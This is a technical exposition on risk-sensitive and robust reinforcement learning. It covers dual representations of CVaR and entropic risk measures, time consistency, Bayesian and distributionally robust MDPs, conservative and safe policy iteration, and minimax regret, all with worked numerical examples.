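Every coherent risk measure has a *dual representation*. When there are finitely many outcomes, some credal set $\mathcal Q$ of distributions over them, called the *risk envelope*, satisfies

$$\rho(X)=\min_{Q\in\mathcal Q}\ \mathbb E_Q[X]$$

for every return $X$. Using the risk measure $\rho$ therefore amounts to letting nature replace the true distribution $P$ with the worst member of $\mathcal Q$.

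For CVaR at level $\lambda$, the envelope contains every $Q$ with $Q(\omega)\le P(\omega)/\lambda$ for each outcome $\omega$, so nature can make an outcome up to $1/\lambda$ times as likely. To check this, take any such $Q$ and any threshold $z$. Then

$$\mathbb E_Q[X]\ \ge\ z-\mathbb E_Q\big[(z-X)_+\big]\ \ge\ z-\frac1\lambda\,\mathbb E_P\big[(z-X)_+\big].$$

CVaR is defined as the maximum of the right-hand side over all $z$, so no member of the set has an expectation below CVaR. Nature reaches CVaR by raising the probabilities of the worst outcomes to their limits until the total is one. The earlier gamble pays 10 with probability 0.90, 0 with probability 0.08 and −20 with probability 0.02. At level 0.05, nature can multiply each probability by up to 20. It raises the probability of −20 to 0.4 and gives the remaining 0.6 to the payoff of 0, so the expectation is −8, the CVaR found earlier.

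The entropic measure is not coherent, and its dual representation has a penalty in place of a set:

$$\mathrm{ERM}_\beta(X)=\min_Q\Big\{\mathbb E_Q[X]+\frac1\beta D(Q\,\|\,P)\Big\}.$$

Nature can choose any distribution over the possible outcomes, but it incurs a penalty for departing from $P$. Its best choice, $Q^*$, weights each outcome in proportion to $P(\omega)e^{-\beta X(\omega)}$. Substituting this into the divergence shows that the expression in braces equals $\mathrm{ERM}_\beta(X)+\frac1\beta D(Q\,\|\,Q^*)$, which is lowest when $Q=Q^*$. In the gamble with $\beta=0.1$, nature raises the probability of −20 from 2 to 26 per cent. This lowers the expected payoff to 0.6, and adding the penalty of 5.2 gives the 5.8 computed earlier.

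Entropic value at risk replaces the price with a limit:

$$\mathrm{EVaR}_\lambda(X)=\min\Big\{\mathbb E_Q[X]:\ D(Q\,\|\,P)\le\log\tfrac1\lambda\Big\}.$$

This follows from the definition of EVaR as the highest value of $\mathrm{ERM}_\beta(X)+\frac{\log\lambda}{\beta}$ over all $\beta$. Inserting the formula for the entropic measure gives $\mathbb E_Q[X]+\frac1\beta\big[D(Q\,\|\,P)-\log\frac1\lambda\big]$, where $1/\beta$ acts as a Lagrange multiplier that enforces the limit $D(Q\,\|\,P)\le\log\frac1\lambda$. The EVaR set contains the CVaR set at the same level, because if no outcome is more than $1/\lambda$ times as likely under $Q$ as under $P$, the average logarithm of that ratio cannot exceed $\log\frac1\lambda$. EVaR is therefore never above CVaR. In the gamble at level 0.05, the EVaR set allows the probability of −20 to rise to 0.86, compared with 0.4 for the CVaR set.

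Under all of these measures, an outcome that $P$ rules out keeps zero probability. Godbout and Durand point out that under CVaR nature can only multiply probabilities, and any multiple of zero is zero. Risk aversion therefore doesn't protect the agent against a transition that is missing from the nominal model. An $L_1$ ball around the same model would include distributions that give this transition positive probability.

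### A limit for each step or for the whole trajectory

Nested CVaR applies the measure at every step to the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state. By the dual representation, the value of an action is then

$$\min_{p\in\mathcal P_{s,a}}\sum_{s'}p(s')\big[r(s,a,s')+\gamma v(s')\big],\qquad \mathcal P_{s,a}=\Big\{p:\ p(s')\le\frac{P(s'\mid s,a)}{\lambda}\ \text{for all } s'\Big\}.$$

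This is the robust Bellman operator, with a separate set for each state and action. Optimising nested CVaR under a known kernel is therefore equivalent to solving an sa-rectangular robust MDP. Chow and colleagues credit this equivalence to Osogami. The sets are probability intervals with lower limits of zero, so interval value iteration solves the problem. Nested EVaR gives a Kullback–Leibler ball of radius $\log\frac1\lambda$ for each state and action.

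Static CVaR gives nature one budget for the whole trajectory. Let $q(s_{t+1}\mid s_0,\dots,s_t)$ be the probability nature assigns to the next state, which can depend on everything so far. Chow and colleagues proved that static CVaR is the worst expected return when, for every possible trajectory,

$$\prod_{t}\frac{q(s_{t+1}\mid s_0,\dots,s_t)}{P(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)}\ \le\ \frac1\lambda.$$

Suppose a task has two independent steps, each of which goes badly with probability 0.1 at a cost of 1, and the risk level is 0.1. The expected cost is 0.2. Static CVaR is the worst-case expected cost when the probability of any run can be multiplied by up to 10. Making the first step certain to go badly uses the whole factor of 10, so the second step keeps its probability of 0.1 and the expected cost is 1.1. Averaging over the worst tenth of runs gives the same figure: this tenth consists of the 1 per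 cent in which both steps go badly and another 9 per cent in which one does, with an average cost of $(0.01\times2+0.09\times1)/0.1=1.1$. Nested CVaR allows a new factor of 10 at each step, so both steps can be made certain to go badly and the cost is 2.

The gap widens with the length of the task. Over ten such steps, the expected cost is 1, static CVaR is 2.8 and nested CVaR is 10, even though the chance of ten bad steps is one in ten billion.

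The budget is shared, so what nature can do in a state depends on what it did earlier, and the uncertainty set is therefore not rectangular. The risk level that Chow and colleagues added to the state tracks the remaining budget, because its reciprocal is the largest factor by which nature can still multiply the probability of the rest of a path.

EVaR has a budget of the same kind. Grand-Clément shows that the sum of the expected divergences at each step may not exceed $\log\frac1\lambda$. The entropic measure instead gives nature a penalty proportional to the divergence. Because the divergence of a whole trajectory is the sum of the expected divergences at each step, the penalty can be applied step by step, and the Bellman equation holds without an extra state variable to track a budget.

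### Time consistency and the distribution of returns

A risk measure is *time-consistent* if evaluating a return directly gives the same result as first evaluating it one step later and then evaluating that value now. It is *law-invariant* if it depends only on the distribution of the return. Nested CVaR is time-consistent but not law-invariant. For example, if a single draw decides whether a loss of 1 occurs, with probability 0.01, nested CVaR at level 0.1 is 0.1. If the same loss occurs only when two successive draws both go badly, each with probability 0.1, nested CVaR is 1.

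Kupper and Schachermayer (2009), in *Representation Results for Law Invariant Time Consistent Functions*, proved that under four assumptions the only measures that are both time-consistent and law-invariant are the entropic ones, including their two limits, the expected return ($\beta=0$) and the worst possible return ($\beta=\infty$). The assumptions are monotonicity, translation invariance, fresh randomness at every step, and that a position which may lose something and can never gain has a negative value. Negative values of $\beta$, which describe a risk-seeking agent, are also allowed, but only the two limits are coherent.

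Independent risks show why CVaR cannot be among them. Let $X$ be a return that the agent learns at the first step and $Y$ an independent return that it learns at the second. After the first step, $Y$ is worth the same amount $\rho(Y)$ whatever happened, so time consistency and translation invariance give

$$\rho(X+Y)=\rho\big(X+\rho(Y)\big)=\rho(X)+\rho(Y).$$

Law invariance extends this to all independent returns, regardless of when the agent learns them. In the two-step task, each cost has a CVaR of 1, so the total cost would have to have a CVaR of 2, but its static CVaR is 1.1.

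The original proof used an infinite horizon, but Beiglböck, Pesenti and Sylvestre (2026), in *Adapted Law Invariance and Time-Consistent Dynamic Risk Measures*, show that two steps are enough. They also argue that law invariance is too strong a requirement when information arrives over time, because it ignores when the agent learns the outcome. Their weaker condition, *adapted* law invariance, treats two risks as the same only if information about them also arrives in the same way. Under a mild continuity condition, the time-consistent measures that satisfy adapted law invariance are exactly those built by nesting law-invariant measures one step at a time, so nested CVaR qualifies. These measures suit an investor who must hold reserves against interim losses better than one who cares only about the final return.

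### Chance averages out, but model errors persist

Chow and colleagues concluded that being risk-sensitive is equivalent to being robust to model errors. The equivalence holds, but the errors it covers depend on the nominal model and the CVaR level $\lambda$, not on the agent's data. A confidence set shrinks as data accumulate, but the CVaR set at level 0.1 allows probabilities up to 10 times their nominal values whether the agent has made ten observations or a million.

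A single budget also gives little protection against a small error that recurs at every step. If the task is extended to 10,000 steps, static CVaR at level 0.1 is about 1,053, only 5 per cent above the expected cost of 1,000, because good and bad luck largely cancel out. If the true probability of a bad step is 0.11 instead of 0.10, the expected cost is 1,100, which exceeds the static CVaR. Nested CVaR covers this error, but only by assuming that all 10,000 steps go badly.

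The two-action example separates the ideas more clearly. Suppose the agent has uniform priors over the two success rates, $p$ between 0.5 and 0.6 for the familiar action and $q$ between 0.3 and 0.9 for the unfamiliar one. Success still pays 10 and failure 0. For a single attempt, only the average success rates, 0.55 and 0.6, matter. If an action fails with probability $f$, the CVaR of its payoff at level $\lambda$ is 0 when $\lambda \le f$ and $10(\lambda-f)/\lambda$ otherwise. At level 0.5, the familiar action is worth 1 and the unfamiliar one 2. The familiar action is not worth more at any level. The same holds for every monotone, law-invariant measure, because the unfamiliar action is more likely to pay 10.

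CVaR can instead be applied to the unknown success rate $p$. The familiar action has an expected payoff of $10p$, and averaging this over the worst fraction $\lambda$ of values of $p$ gives $5+0.5\lambda$. The same calculation for the unfamiliar action gives $3+3\lambda$, so the agent prefers the familiar action whenever $\lambda$ is below 0.8. As $\lambda$ approaches 0, the values approach the worst cases of 5 and 3, and at $\lambda=1$ they are the midpoint values of 5.5 and 6.

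Two agents with the same beliefs, risk measure and risk level can thus make opposite choices. One applies the measure to the return itself. The other first takes the expected return under each kernel and then applies the measure across kernels:

$$\rho\Big(\sum_t\gamma^t r_t\Big)\qquad\text{or}\qquad \rho\big(R(\pi,\tilde P)\big),$$

where $\tilde P$ is the unknown kernel, treated as a random variable. The first expression measures risk over outcomes and the second measures risk over models.

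Risk aversion and worst-case planning become more similar when the agent makes repeated attempts. Suppose the agent must commit to one action for all its attempts, and the success rate stays the same throughout. The table gives the level-0.5 CVaR of the average payoff per attempt.

| Number of attempts | Familiar | Unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 10 | 4.20 | 4.14 |
| Limit of very many | 5.25 | 4.50 |

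With more attempts, chance averages out and the unknown success rate accounts for more of the remaining risk. In the limit, the figures equal those for risk over models.

### Percentile, soft-robust and Bayesian risk objectives

Several objectives in the literature differ only in the measure they apply to the expected return across models. The table uses the two-action example with the same uniform priors.

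| Objective | Measure applied across models | Familiar | Unfamiliar | When the agent chooses the familiar action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust | Lowest value | 5 | 3 | Always |
| Percentile | VaR, level 0.1 | 5.1 | 3.6 | At levels below 0.4 |
| Bayesian risk | CVaR, level 0.1 | 5.05 | 3.3 | At levels below 0.8 |
| Multi-model | Average | 5.5 | 6 | Never |
| Optimistic | Highest value | 6 | 9 | Never |

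*Percentile optimisation* looks for the policy with the highest percentile value, which is the largest $z$ such that the policy's expected return is at least $z$ with probability $1-\lambda$ under the agent's beliefs. Credible sets provide this guarantee indirectly, because a policy's worst-case value over the set is a lower bound on its percentile value, though often a loose one.

*Bayesian risk* objectives apply a measure such as CVaR to the posterior. Unlike the percentile, CVaR depends on how bad the returns are under the worst fraction of kernels. Authors use the term *soft-robust* differently. Grand-Clément uses it for a penalty on nature's departures from the nominal kernel, like the one in the entropic measure, and notes that others use it for the average over models. *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* applies it to objectives that use measures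 other than VaR across models.

Most of these objectives do not satisfy a Bellman equation. For example, suppose the earlier machine, which earns 1 in every period it runs, now has a discount factor of 0.5 and an unknown probability of continuing, uniform between 0 and 1. Averaging its value over that probability gives $2\log2\approx1.39$, but a Bellman equation with the average probability of one half gives 1.33. The values differ because a machine that is still running after several periods probably has a high probability of continuing, whereas in the Bellman equation that probability is drawn afresh every period.

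The same 2026 paper proves that, among monotone, law-invariant measures, only the worst case and the best case satisfy a Bellman equation in every problem if the kernel is unknown but fixed. This holds even when the agent's beliefs about different states are independent. If a new kernel is drawn at every step, the average also satisfies one. The entropic measure works for risk over outcomes but fails for risk over models, because there the next state's value is multiplied by a discount factor and a probability. The measure therefore has to scale with the rewards, and the entropic measure does not. CVaR again fails because it is not additive over independent risks.

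With a fixed kernel, percentile and multi-model optimisation are NP-hard, so an efficient general algorithm is unlikely to exist. The multi-model problem is hard even with two possible kernels. The 2026 paper lists the complexity as unknown for CVaR and the entropic measure across models. The worst case is therefore attractive partly because an agent can compute it, even if a percentile describes the agent's aims better.

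### Uncertainty about the prior

These objectives require a prior over kernels. A *distributionally robust MDP* replaces this prior with a set of priors and evaluates each policy under the worst one. In the standard version, a new kernel is drawn from that worst prior at every step, independently in each state, and the agent never sees it.

The probability of each next state is its average over the possible kernels, so two distributions with the same average kernel give the same transition probabilities. Replacing every distribution in the set with its average gives an ordinary s-rectangular robust MDP. Grand-Clément proves, following Xu and Mannor, that this MDP has the same value as the original problem if the set of averages is closed and convex, and that a stationary policy is optimal.

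The benefit is that nature has a smaller set to choose from. In the two-action example, suppose the agent accepts that $q$ could be as low as 0.3 but is confident that it averages at least 0.55. The unfamiliar action's worst-case expected payoff is then 5.5, which beats the familiar action's worst case of 5. In practice, the set is often a *Wasserstein ball*, which limits how far, on average, nature can move probability. If the starting point is a list of sampled kernels, nature can move each one as long as the average movement stays within the limit, and the agent faces the average of the moved kernels.

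The simplification depends on nature drawing the kernel repeatedly. If nature draws it once and keeps it, this is already the multi-model problem, even when the set contains only one prior.

### Methods for both kinds of uncertainty

An agent may need protection from both bad luck and a wrong model. One approach is to maximise the lowest CVaR at level $\lambda$ over an uncertainty set. Ni and Lai (2024), in *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Value-at-Risk*, study sets in which each transition probability is at most $K$ times its nominal value. They state that the problem is equivalent to maximising ordinary CVaR under the nominal kernel at the stricter level $\lambda/K$.

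This holds for a single step and for nested CVaR, but not for the CVaR of the total return. In the two-step task with $K=2$ and $\lambda=0.1$, nature can raise the probability of a bad step to 0.2 at both steps. The CVaR of the total cost is then $(0.04\times2+0.06\times1)/0.1=1.4$, while the nominal kernel at level 0.05 gives 1.2. The results differ because nature can apply the factor $K$ at every step, so its effects multiply along the trajectory, whereas CVaR at the adjusted level applies it once to the trajectory as a whole. Ni and Lai also solve the reduced problem with the algorithm that Hau and colleagues refuted.

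Rigter combines the two kinds of uncertainty in a single distribution. In a *Bayes-adaptive MDP*, the state includes the agent's current belief about the kernel, and the agent updates this belief after every transition. The total return is random because of both chance and the unknown kernel, and Rigter maximises its CVaR. For one attempt in the two-action example, this objective is the CVaR of the payoff, so the agent has no reason to prefer the familiar action. Over a longer task, uncertainty about the kernel matters more, as in the table of repeated attempts, but the agent can also learn from early results and switch actions. Rigter's algorithm uses tree search and Bayesian optimisation. Hau and colleagues note that the 2021 paper on this method extended Chow and colleagues' recursion to the Bayesian setting without proof, so the resulting policy may not have the highest CVaR.

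Rigter also applies robustness and risk aversion separately to offline reinforcement learning, where the agent learns from a fixed dataset and cannot explore. A policy optimised in a model learned from such data tends to exploit the model's errors in regions the data do not cover. One of Rigter's algorithms trains the model adversarially, so that it predicts poor results for actions outside the data. Another optimises a risk-sensitive objective, which keeps the policy away from those regions.

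## Conservative policy iteration

Kakade and Langford introduced *conservative policy iteration* in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning* (2002). The method assumes a single true kernel, without pessimism, and moves the policy only part of the way towards one that looks better. It limits changes to the policy, whereas worst-case planning guards against errors in the model. Neither form of caution implies the other. For example, an agent that moves towards an unfamiliar action in many small steps still ends up taking it.

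### How a greedy step can make a policy worse

The greedy step of policy iteration switches to the action with the highest computed value in every state. This cannot lower the return if the values are exact. When there are too many states to list, the agent has to estimate the values, and the guarantee no longer holds.

Kakade and Langford normalise returns by multiplying them by $1-\gamma$ to measure the possible damage. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, so do the normalised values $V_\pi(s)$ and the normalised return from the start, $J(\pi)=(1-\gamma)R(\pi,P)$. If the estimated values are off by at most $\eta$, the greedy policy can be worse than the old one by up to $2\gamma\eta/(1-\gamma)$. With $\gamma=0.99$ and $\eta=0.01$, this bound is 1.98, about twice the range of values.

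A small example with $\gamma=0.9$ shows how the damage arises. The agent starts in a home state, where the old policy earns 0.5 per step and stays. A new policy would earn 1 there but move to an away state. In the away state, the old policy earns 0.5 and returns home, while the new one earns 0 and stays. The old policy is worth 0.5 in both states. The *advantage* of an action is what the agent gains by taking it once and then returning to the old policy:

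$$A_\pi(s,a)=\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\big[(1-\gamma)\,r(s,a,s')+\gamma V_\pi(s')\big]-V_\pi(s).$$

The new action has an advantage of $0.1\times1+0.9\times0.5-0.5=0.05$ at home and −0.05 away. The old policy never visits the away state, so the agent has no data there and can easily mistake the bad action for a good one. The new policy looks better in the states the agent has visited, but an agent that switches to it outright earns 1 once and then nothing, so its value falls from 0.5 to 0.1.

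### The performance difference lemma

The comparison failed because it weighted the states by how often the old policy visits them. The *performance difference lemma* gives the correct weights. For any two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$,

$$J(\pi')-J(\pi)=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_s d_{\pi'}(s)\sum_a\pi'(a\mid s)\,A_\pi(s,a),$$

where $d_{\pi'}(s)$ is the discounted share of time that the new policy spends in $s$. For the proof, follow the new policy and credit each step with

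$$(1-\gamma)\,r_t+\gamma V_\pi(s_{t+1})-V_\pi(s_t).$$

In the discounted sum of these credits, all the value terms cancel except $-V_\pi(s_0)$, so the expected sum is $J(\pi')-J(\pi)$. The expected credit for a single step is the advantage of the action taken.

In the example, the agent spends a tenth of its discounted time at home under the new policy and the rest away. The policy's average advantage is $0.1\times0.05-0.9\times0.05=-0.04$, and dividing by $1-\gamma$ gives the loss of 0.4.

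### Mixing the old policy with the new one

The agent does not know $d_{\pi'}$ before it tries the new policy. But if the policy changes only slightly, so do the states it visits. Kakade and Langford therefore use a mixture,

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(a\mid s)=(1-\alpha)\,\pi(a\mid s)+\alpha\,\pi'(a\mid s),$$

which follows the candidate $\pi'$ with probability $\alpha$ at each step and the old policy otherwise. Running the old policy provides an estimate of the *policy advantage*, the candidate's average advantage in the states that the old policy visits:

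$$\mathbb A=\sum_s d_\pi(s)\sum_a\pi'(a\mid s)\,A_\pi(s,a).$$

Let $\epsilon$ be the largest absolute value, over all states, of the candidate's expected advantage $\sum_a\pi'(a\mid s)A_\pi(s,a)$. Then

$$J(\pi_{\text{new}})-J(\pi)\ \ge\ \frac{\alpha}{1-\gamma}\left(\mathbb A-\frac{2\alpha\gamma\epsilon}{1-\gamma(1-\alpha)}\right).$$

The proof asks whether the candidate has already intervened. With probability $(1-\alpha)^t$, all actions before time $t$ came from the old policy, so the agent is where the old policy would have taken it. Otherwise it may be anywhere, and using the old distribution overstates the candidate's expected advantage by at most $2\epsilon$. The candidate acts at time $t$ with probability $\alpha$, so the total error is at most

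$$2\alpha\epsilon\sum_t\gamma^t\big[1-(1-\alpha)^t\big]=\frac{2\alpha^2\gamma\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)\big(1-\gamma(1-\alpha)\big)},$$

which is the penalty in the bound. For small $\alpha$, the gain grows in proportion to $\alpha$ and the penalty in proportion to $\alpha^2$, so some step is safe whenever $\mathbb A$ is positive.

The agent usually doesn't know $\epsilon$, but with normalised values it cannot exceed 1. Replacing $\epsilon$ by 1 and simplifying the fraction gives a weaker bound, $\frac{\alpha}{1-\gamma}\big(\mathbb A-\frac{2\alpha}{1-\gamma}\big)$, which is highest at

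$$\alpha=\frac{(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb A}{4},\qquad\text{with a guaranteed gain of}\quad\frac{\mathbb A^2}{8}.$$

In the example, the step is $0.1\times0.05/4=0.00125$ and the guaranteed gain is 0.0003. With unnormalised returns, advantages are $1/(1-\gamma)$ times as large, so the formula for the same step becomes $(1-\gamma)^2\mathbb A/4$.

### When the algorithm stops

The algorithm needs a learner that proposes candidates whose policy advantage is within some tolerance $\tau$ of the best possible. To provide one, it is enough to estimate advantages with an average error below $\tau/2$ over the states the old policy visits. A greedy step would need accurate estimates in every state. Each round has four steps:

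1. Ask the learner for a candidate $\pi'$.
2. Run the old policy to estimate $\mathbb A$ to within $\tau/3$.
3. If the estimate is below $2\tau/3$, stop and keep the old policy.
4. Otherwise, subtract $\tau/3$ from the estimate, use the result as $\mathbb A$ in the formula for the step, and start again.

Every update raises the value by at least $(\tau/3)^2/8=\tau^2/72$. Since the value cannot exceed 1, the algorithm stops after at most $72/\tau^2$ rounds. When it stops, no policy has a policy advantage of $2\tau$ or more. These statements all hold simultaneously with probability $1-\delta$, provided each estimate uses enough data.

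A small policy advantage does not by itself mean that the policy is nearly optimal, because the old policy may never visit the states that matter. Kakade and Langford give the example of a 50-state corridor in which two of the three actions lead away from the goal. An agent that acts at random takes about $10^{15}$ steps to reach the goal, and until then every action looks equally good. They therefore assume that the agent can restart from states drawn from a broad distribution $\mu$, as it can in a simulator. The final policy $\pi$ then falls short of an optimal policy $\pi^*$ by at most

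$$\frac{2\tau}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\max_s\frac{d_{\pi^*}(s)}{\mu(s)}.$$

The ratio is small if $\mu$ covers the states that an optimal policy visits. But even a good $\mu$ gives a weak guarantee. With $\gamma=0.9$, $\tau=0.001$ and a ratio of 2, the shortfall can be as large as 0.4, after up to 72 million updates. With restarts, each update raises the average value over $\mu$, but the value from the actual starting state may fall.

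### Safe policy iteration and trust regions

Later work looked for larger steps with the same kind of guarantee. In *Safe Policy Iteration*, Metelli, Pirotta and colleagues (2021) replace the worst-case constants by two measured quantities. One is the average $L_1$ distance $D$ between the action probabilities of the two policies in the states the old policy visits. The other is the gap $\Delta$ between the highest and lowest expected advantage of the candidate across all states. The step is

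$$\alpha=\min\Big\{1,\ \frac{(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb A}{\gamma D\Delta}\Big\}.$$

In the home-and-away example, $D=2$ and $\Delta=0.1$. The table compares the resulting step with the others.

| Rule | Step | Guaranteed gain | Actual gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple rule, $(1-\gamma)\mathbb A/4$ | 0.00125 | 0.0003 | 0.0006 |
| Safe policy iteration | 0.028 | 0.0069 | 0.013 |
| Full 2002 bound with $\epsilon$ known | 0.046 | 0.0095 | 0.021 |
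| Best mixture | 0.28 | – | 0.069 |
| Full switch | 1 | – | −0.40 |

The simple rule takes small steps mainly because it replaces $\epsilon=0.05$ with 1. Safe policy iteration can also take a full step when the two policies are already close. It therefore reaches the optimum in finitely many updates if values are exact, the optimal policy is unique and every state is visited regularly, whereas the simple rule only approaches the optimum. Another version by Metelli and colleagues chooses a separate step for each state, and would leave the old policy unchanged in the away state.

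*Trust-region policy optimisation* (2015) replaces the mixture with a limit on the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the old and new policies. As Iwaki and Asada explain in *On- and Off-Policy Monotonic Policy Improvement* (2017), the theory requires a limit on the largest divergence in any state, which is intractable to compute in a large problem. The algorithm instead limits the average divergence over visited states, so its guarantee is only approximate. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used successor from 2017, also descends from conservative policy iteration.

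### Beyond tabular problems

PPO and its relatives usually run with neural networks, although the guarantees they inherit assume accurate values for essentially every state and action. Eshwar, Thoppe and colleagues (2025), in *Monotone and Conservative Policy Iteration Beyond the Tabular Case*, close part of this gap by changing how the agent evaluates a policy. They accept an estimate $f$ only if, for every state and action,

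$$f(s,a)\ \le\ \sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\Big[r(s,a,s')+\gamma\sum_{a'}\pi(a'\mid s')f(s',a')\Big].$$

Repeatedly replacing $f$ with the right-hand side cannot lower it and converges to the policy's true values, so $f$ never overestimates them. Among the estimates that satisfy this condition and are nowhere below the previous one, the algorithm picks the one farthest from the previous estimate. It then mixes the old policy with the greedy policy for $f$, using the step size that maximises a new lower bound on improvement.

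The bound compares the new policy's true value with the old policy's certified estimate, because the old policy's true value is unknown. The agent's return can therefore fall after an update, but not below this certified estimate, which never decreases from one update to the next.

Eshwar and colleagues tested the method on an inventory problem and on a chain of 50 states with rewards in only two of them. A variant with the same evaluation but full greedy steps had the best average results on both. The conservative variant was competitive, though its results varied more on the inventory problem, and the 2002 algorithm learned very slowly on the chain. The cautious estimates thus seem to have mattered more than the small steps in these tests. They can also stop the algorithm from improving if the class of functions contains no higher estimate that meets the condition.

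### When the kernel is known only within bounds

The 2002 theorem holds for any kernel, so an agent with an uncertainty set $\mathcal P$ can apply it to each kernel in turn. Write $\mathbb A_P$ and $\epsilon_P$ for the policy advantage and the largest expected advantage under $P$. Taking the minimum over kernels gives

$$\min_{P\in\mathcal P}\big[J(\pi_{\text{new}},P)-J(\pi,P)\big]\ \ge\ \frac{\alpha}{1-\gamma}\left(\min_{P\in\mathcal P}\mathbb A_P-\frac{2\alpha\gamma\,\max_P\epsilon_P}{1-\gamma(1-\alpha)}\right).$$

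The theorem implies that a step is safe under every kernel if the worst-case advantage exceeds the penalty, even if the set is not rectangular. If the worst-case advantage is zero or negative, the bound does not guarantee that any step is safe. If the worst-case advantage is negative, there is a kernel under which any small enough step lowers the return.

Suppose that in the home state the new action earns 1 with probability $q$ and 0 otherwise. Its advantage is then $0.1(q-0.5)$. If $q$ is known to be 1, the bound guarantees improvement for every step size below 0.11. If $q$ is known only to lie between 0.8 and 1, this limit falls to 0.048. If $q$ could be 0.5 or lower, the bound doesn't guarantee improvement for any step size.

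Improvement under every kernel is a strict requirement, which *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret* (2016) also imposes when it compares a whole new policy with a baseline. In the two-action example, the familiar action gives an average reward of 5 to 6 and the unfamiliar one 3 to 9. The worst-case advantage of switching from the familiar action to the unfamiliar one is $3-6=-3$, and that of switching the other way is $5-9=-4$. Because both are negative, the agent keeps whichever action it started with, even though it would choose the familiar one under worst-case planning.

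An agent that only wants to raise its worst-case value can use a weaker test. Let $P_\pi$ be the worst kernel for the old policy and $P_{\text{new}}$ the worst for the new one. The old policy does at least as well under $P_{\text{new}}$ as under $P_\pi$, so

$$J(\pi_{\text{new}},P_{\text{new}})-J(\pi,P_\pi)\ \ge\ J(\pi_{\text{new}},P_{\text{new}})-J(\pi,P_{\text{new}}).$$

It is therefore enough to apply the improvement bound at $P_{\text{new}}$. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Under Model Mismatch* (Sun, He and colleagues, 2024) proves a trust-region version of this for sa-rectangular sets. In the two-action example, the worst kernel for any mixture makes the familiar action worth 5 and the other worth 3. A move to the familiar action therefore passes the test, with an advantage of 2, and the reverse move fails.

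$P_{\text{new}}$ depends on the policy the agent is still looking for, so Sun and colleagues use the old policy's worst kernel instead. Because the resulting expression may not be a valid lower bound, they prove a separate guarantee for their algorithm.

The lemma itself also weakens. *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty* (Kim and Sreenath, 2026) states a worst-case version as an equality, with advantages computed under the old policy's worst kernel and states weighted by how often the new policy visits them under its own worst kernel. In general, this formula gives only a lower bound on the change in worst-case value. Suppose the agent reaches X or Y, each with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7. Y is worth 0.5 under both policies, while X is worth 1 under the old policy and 0 under the new one. Ignoring discounting, the worst-case value falls from 0.65 to 0.15,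 a loss of 0.5, but the formula gives a loss of 0.7.

*Robust Regularized Policy Iteration under Transition Uncertainty* (Lin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) combines both forms of caution without a certified step size. Each new policy maximises the worst-case return minus a penalty for diverging from the previous policy. Keeping the previous policy incurs no penalty, so the new policy's worst-case return minus its penalty must be at least as high as the previous policy's worst-case return. The penalty is never negative, so the worst-case return never falls from one policy to the next. This argument requires solving each penalised problem exactly, but in practice Lin and colleagues use neural networks and replace the uncertainty set with a few learned models.

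### How small the certified steps are

With $\gamma=0.99$ and a policy advantage of 0.01, the simple rule gives a step of 0.000025 and a guaranteed gain of 0.0000125. Raising the value by 0.1 could take 8,000 such updates, each with a fresh estimate of the advantage. Each estimate takes on the order of $1/\tau^2$ trajectories, and the algorithm may run for $72/\tau^2$ rounds, so halving the tolerance $\tau$ multiplies the worst-case data requirement by at least 16.

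Scherrer (2013), in *On the Performance Bounds of some Policy Search Dynamic Programming Algorithms*, calls the certified step very conservative and the resulting algorithm very slow. A comparable greedy method needs only a number of rounds proportional to $\log(1/\tau)$, but its guarantee can be arbitrarily worse. According to Scherrer, a fixed step such as 0.1 works well in practice. In the home-and-away example, it raises the value by 0.041, about 65 times as much as the simple rule's step. But a fixed step does not, in general, guarantee that every update is an improvement. Scherrer also proposes taking full greedy steps while keeping all the earlier policies, so that the agent follows the newest policy for one time step, then the one before it, and so on. This gives a guarantee similar to that of conservative policy iteration in about the time the greedy method takes.

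Later methods take larger steps, but these depend on quantities that are hard to obtain. Zhu, Kitamura and Matsubara (2021), in *Cautious Policy Programming*, note that the distance and advantage terms in these methods' bounds require a search over the whole state and action space, which has confined the algorithms to small problems. They also cite experiments on the simple, standard task of balancing a pole on a cart, in which a state-of-the-art method with guaranteed improvement did no better than an ordinary heuristic optimiser.

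With an uncertainty set, evaluating a policy also requires finding the worst kernel. If the set isn't rectangular, this search may have to proceed in small steps as well. *Policy Gradient Algorithms for Robust MDPs with Non-Rectangular Uncertainty Sets* (2023) proves a minimum gain for each step of the search and uses it to derive an upper bound on the number of steps. With $\gamma=0.9$ and a tolerance of 0.1, the bound is about 65 million steps to evaluate a single policy.

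## Regret and improvement over an existing policy

The main objection to maximising worst-case value is that it can mean rejecting an option that is better under most kernels. Suppose the unfamiliar action in the two-action example succeeded with a probability between 0.49 and 0.95, while the familiar one stayed between 0.5 and 0.6. The unfamiliar action would be better in 87 per cent of the uncertainty set, measured by area. By choosing it, the agent could gain up to 4.5 and lose at most 1.1. A worst-case planner would still reject it, because its worst-case value is 4.9 and the familiar action's is 5. Rigter makes the same complaint about robust policies in general, that they may give up performance in the vast majority of cases to do better in a very unlikely one.

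Words like "most" and "unlikely" presuppose some weighting of the kernels, which bounds alone don't provide. Percentile and soft-robust objectives answer the objection by adding one. But part of the objection needs no weighting. As Engelen, Junges and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Policy Portfolios for Robust Markov Decision Processes*, point out, a low worst-case value can mean that the policy is bad or that the environment is hard for every policy. In the following example, two policies face two possible kernels:

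| Policy | Return under the harsh kernel | Return under the mild kernel | Worst-case value | Largest shortfall from the better policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.1 | 2 | 1.1 | 8 |
| B | 1.0 | 10 | 1.0 | 0.1 |

Worst-case planning picks A, which gains 0.1 when the kernel allows little gain but gives up 8 when it allows a large one. An alternative criterion, based on the last column, compares each policy with the best that was achievable under the same kernel.

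### Minimax regret

The *regret* of a policy under a kernel is the difference between the best return possible under that kernel and the policy's own return. A minimax-regret policy makes the largest regret over the uncertainty set as small as possible:

$$\min_\pi\ \max_{P\in\mathcal P}\ \Big[\max_{\pi'}R(\pi',P)-R(\pi,P)\Big].$$

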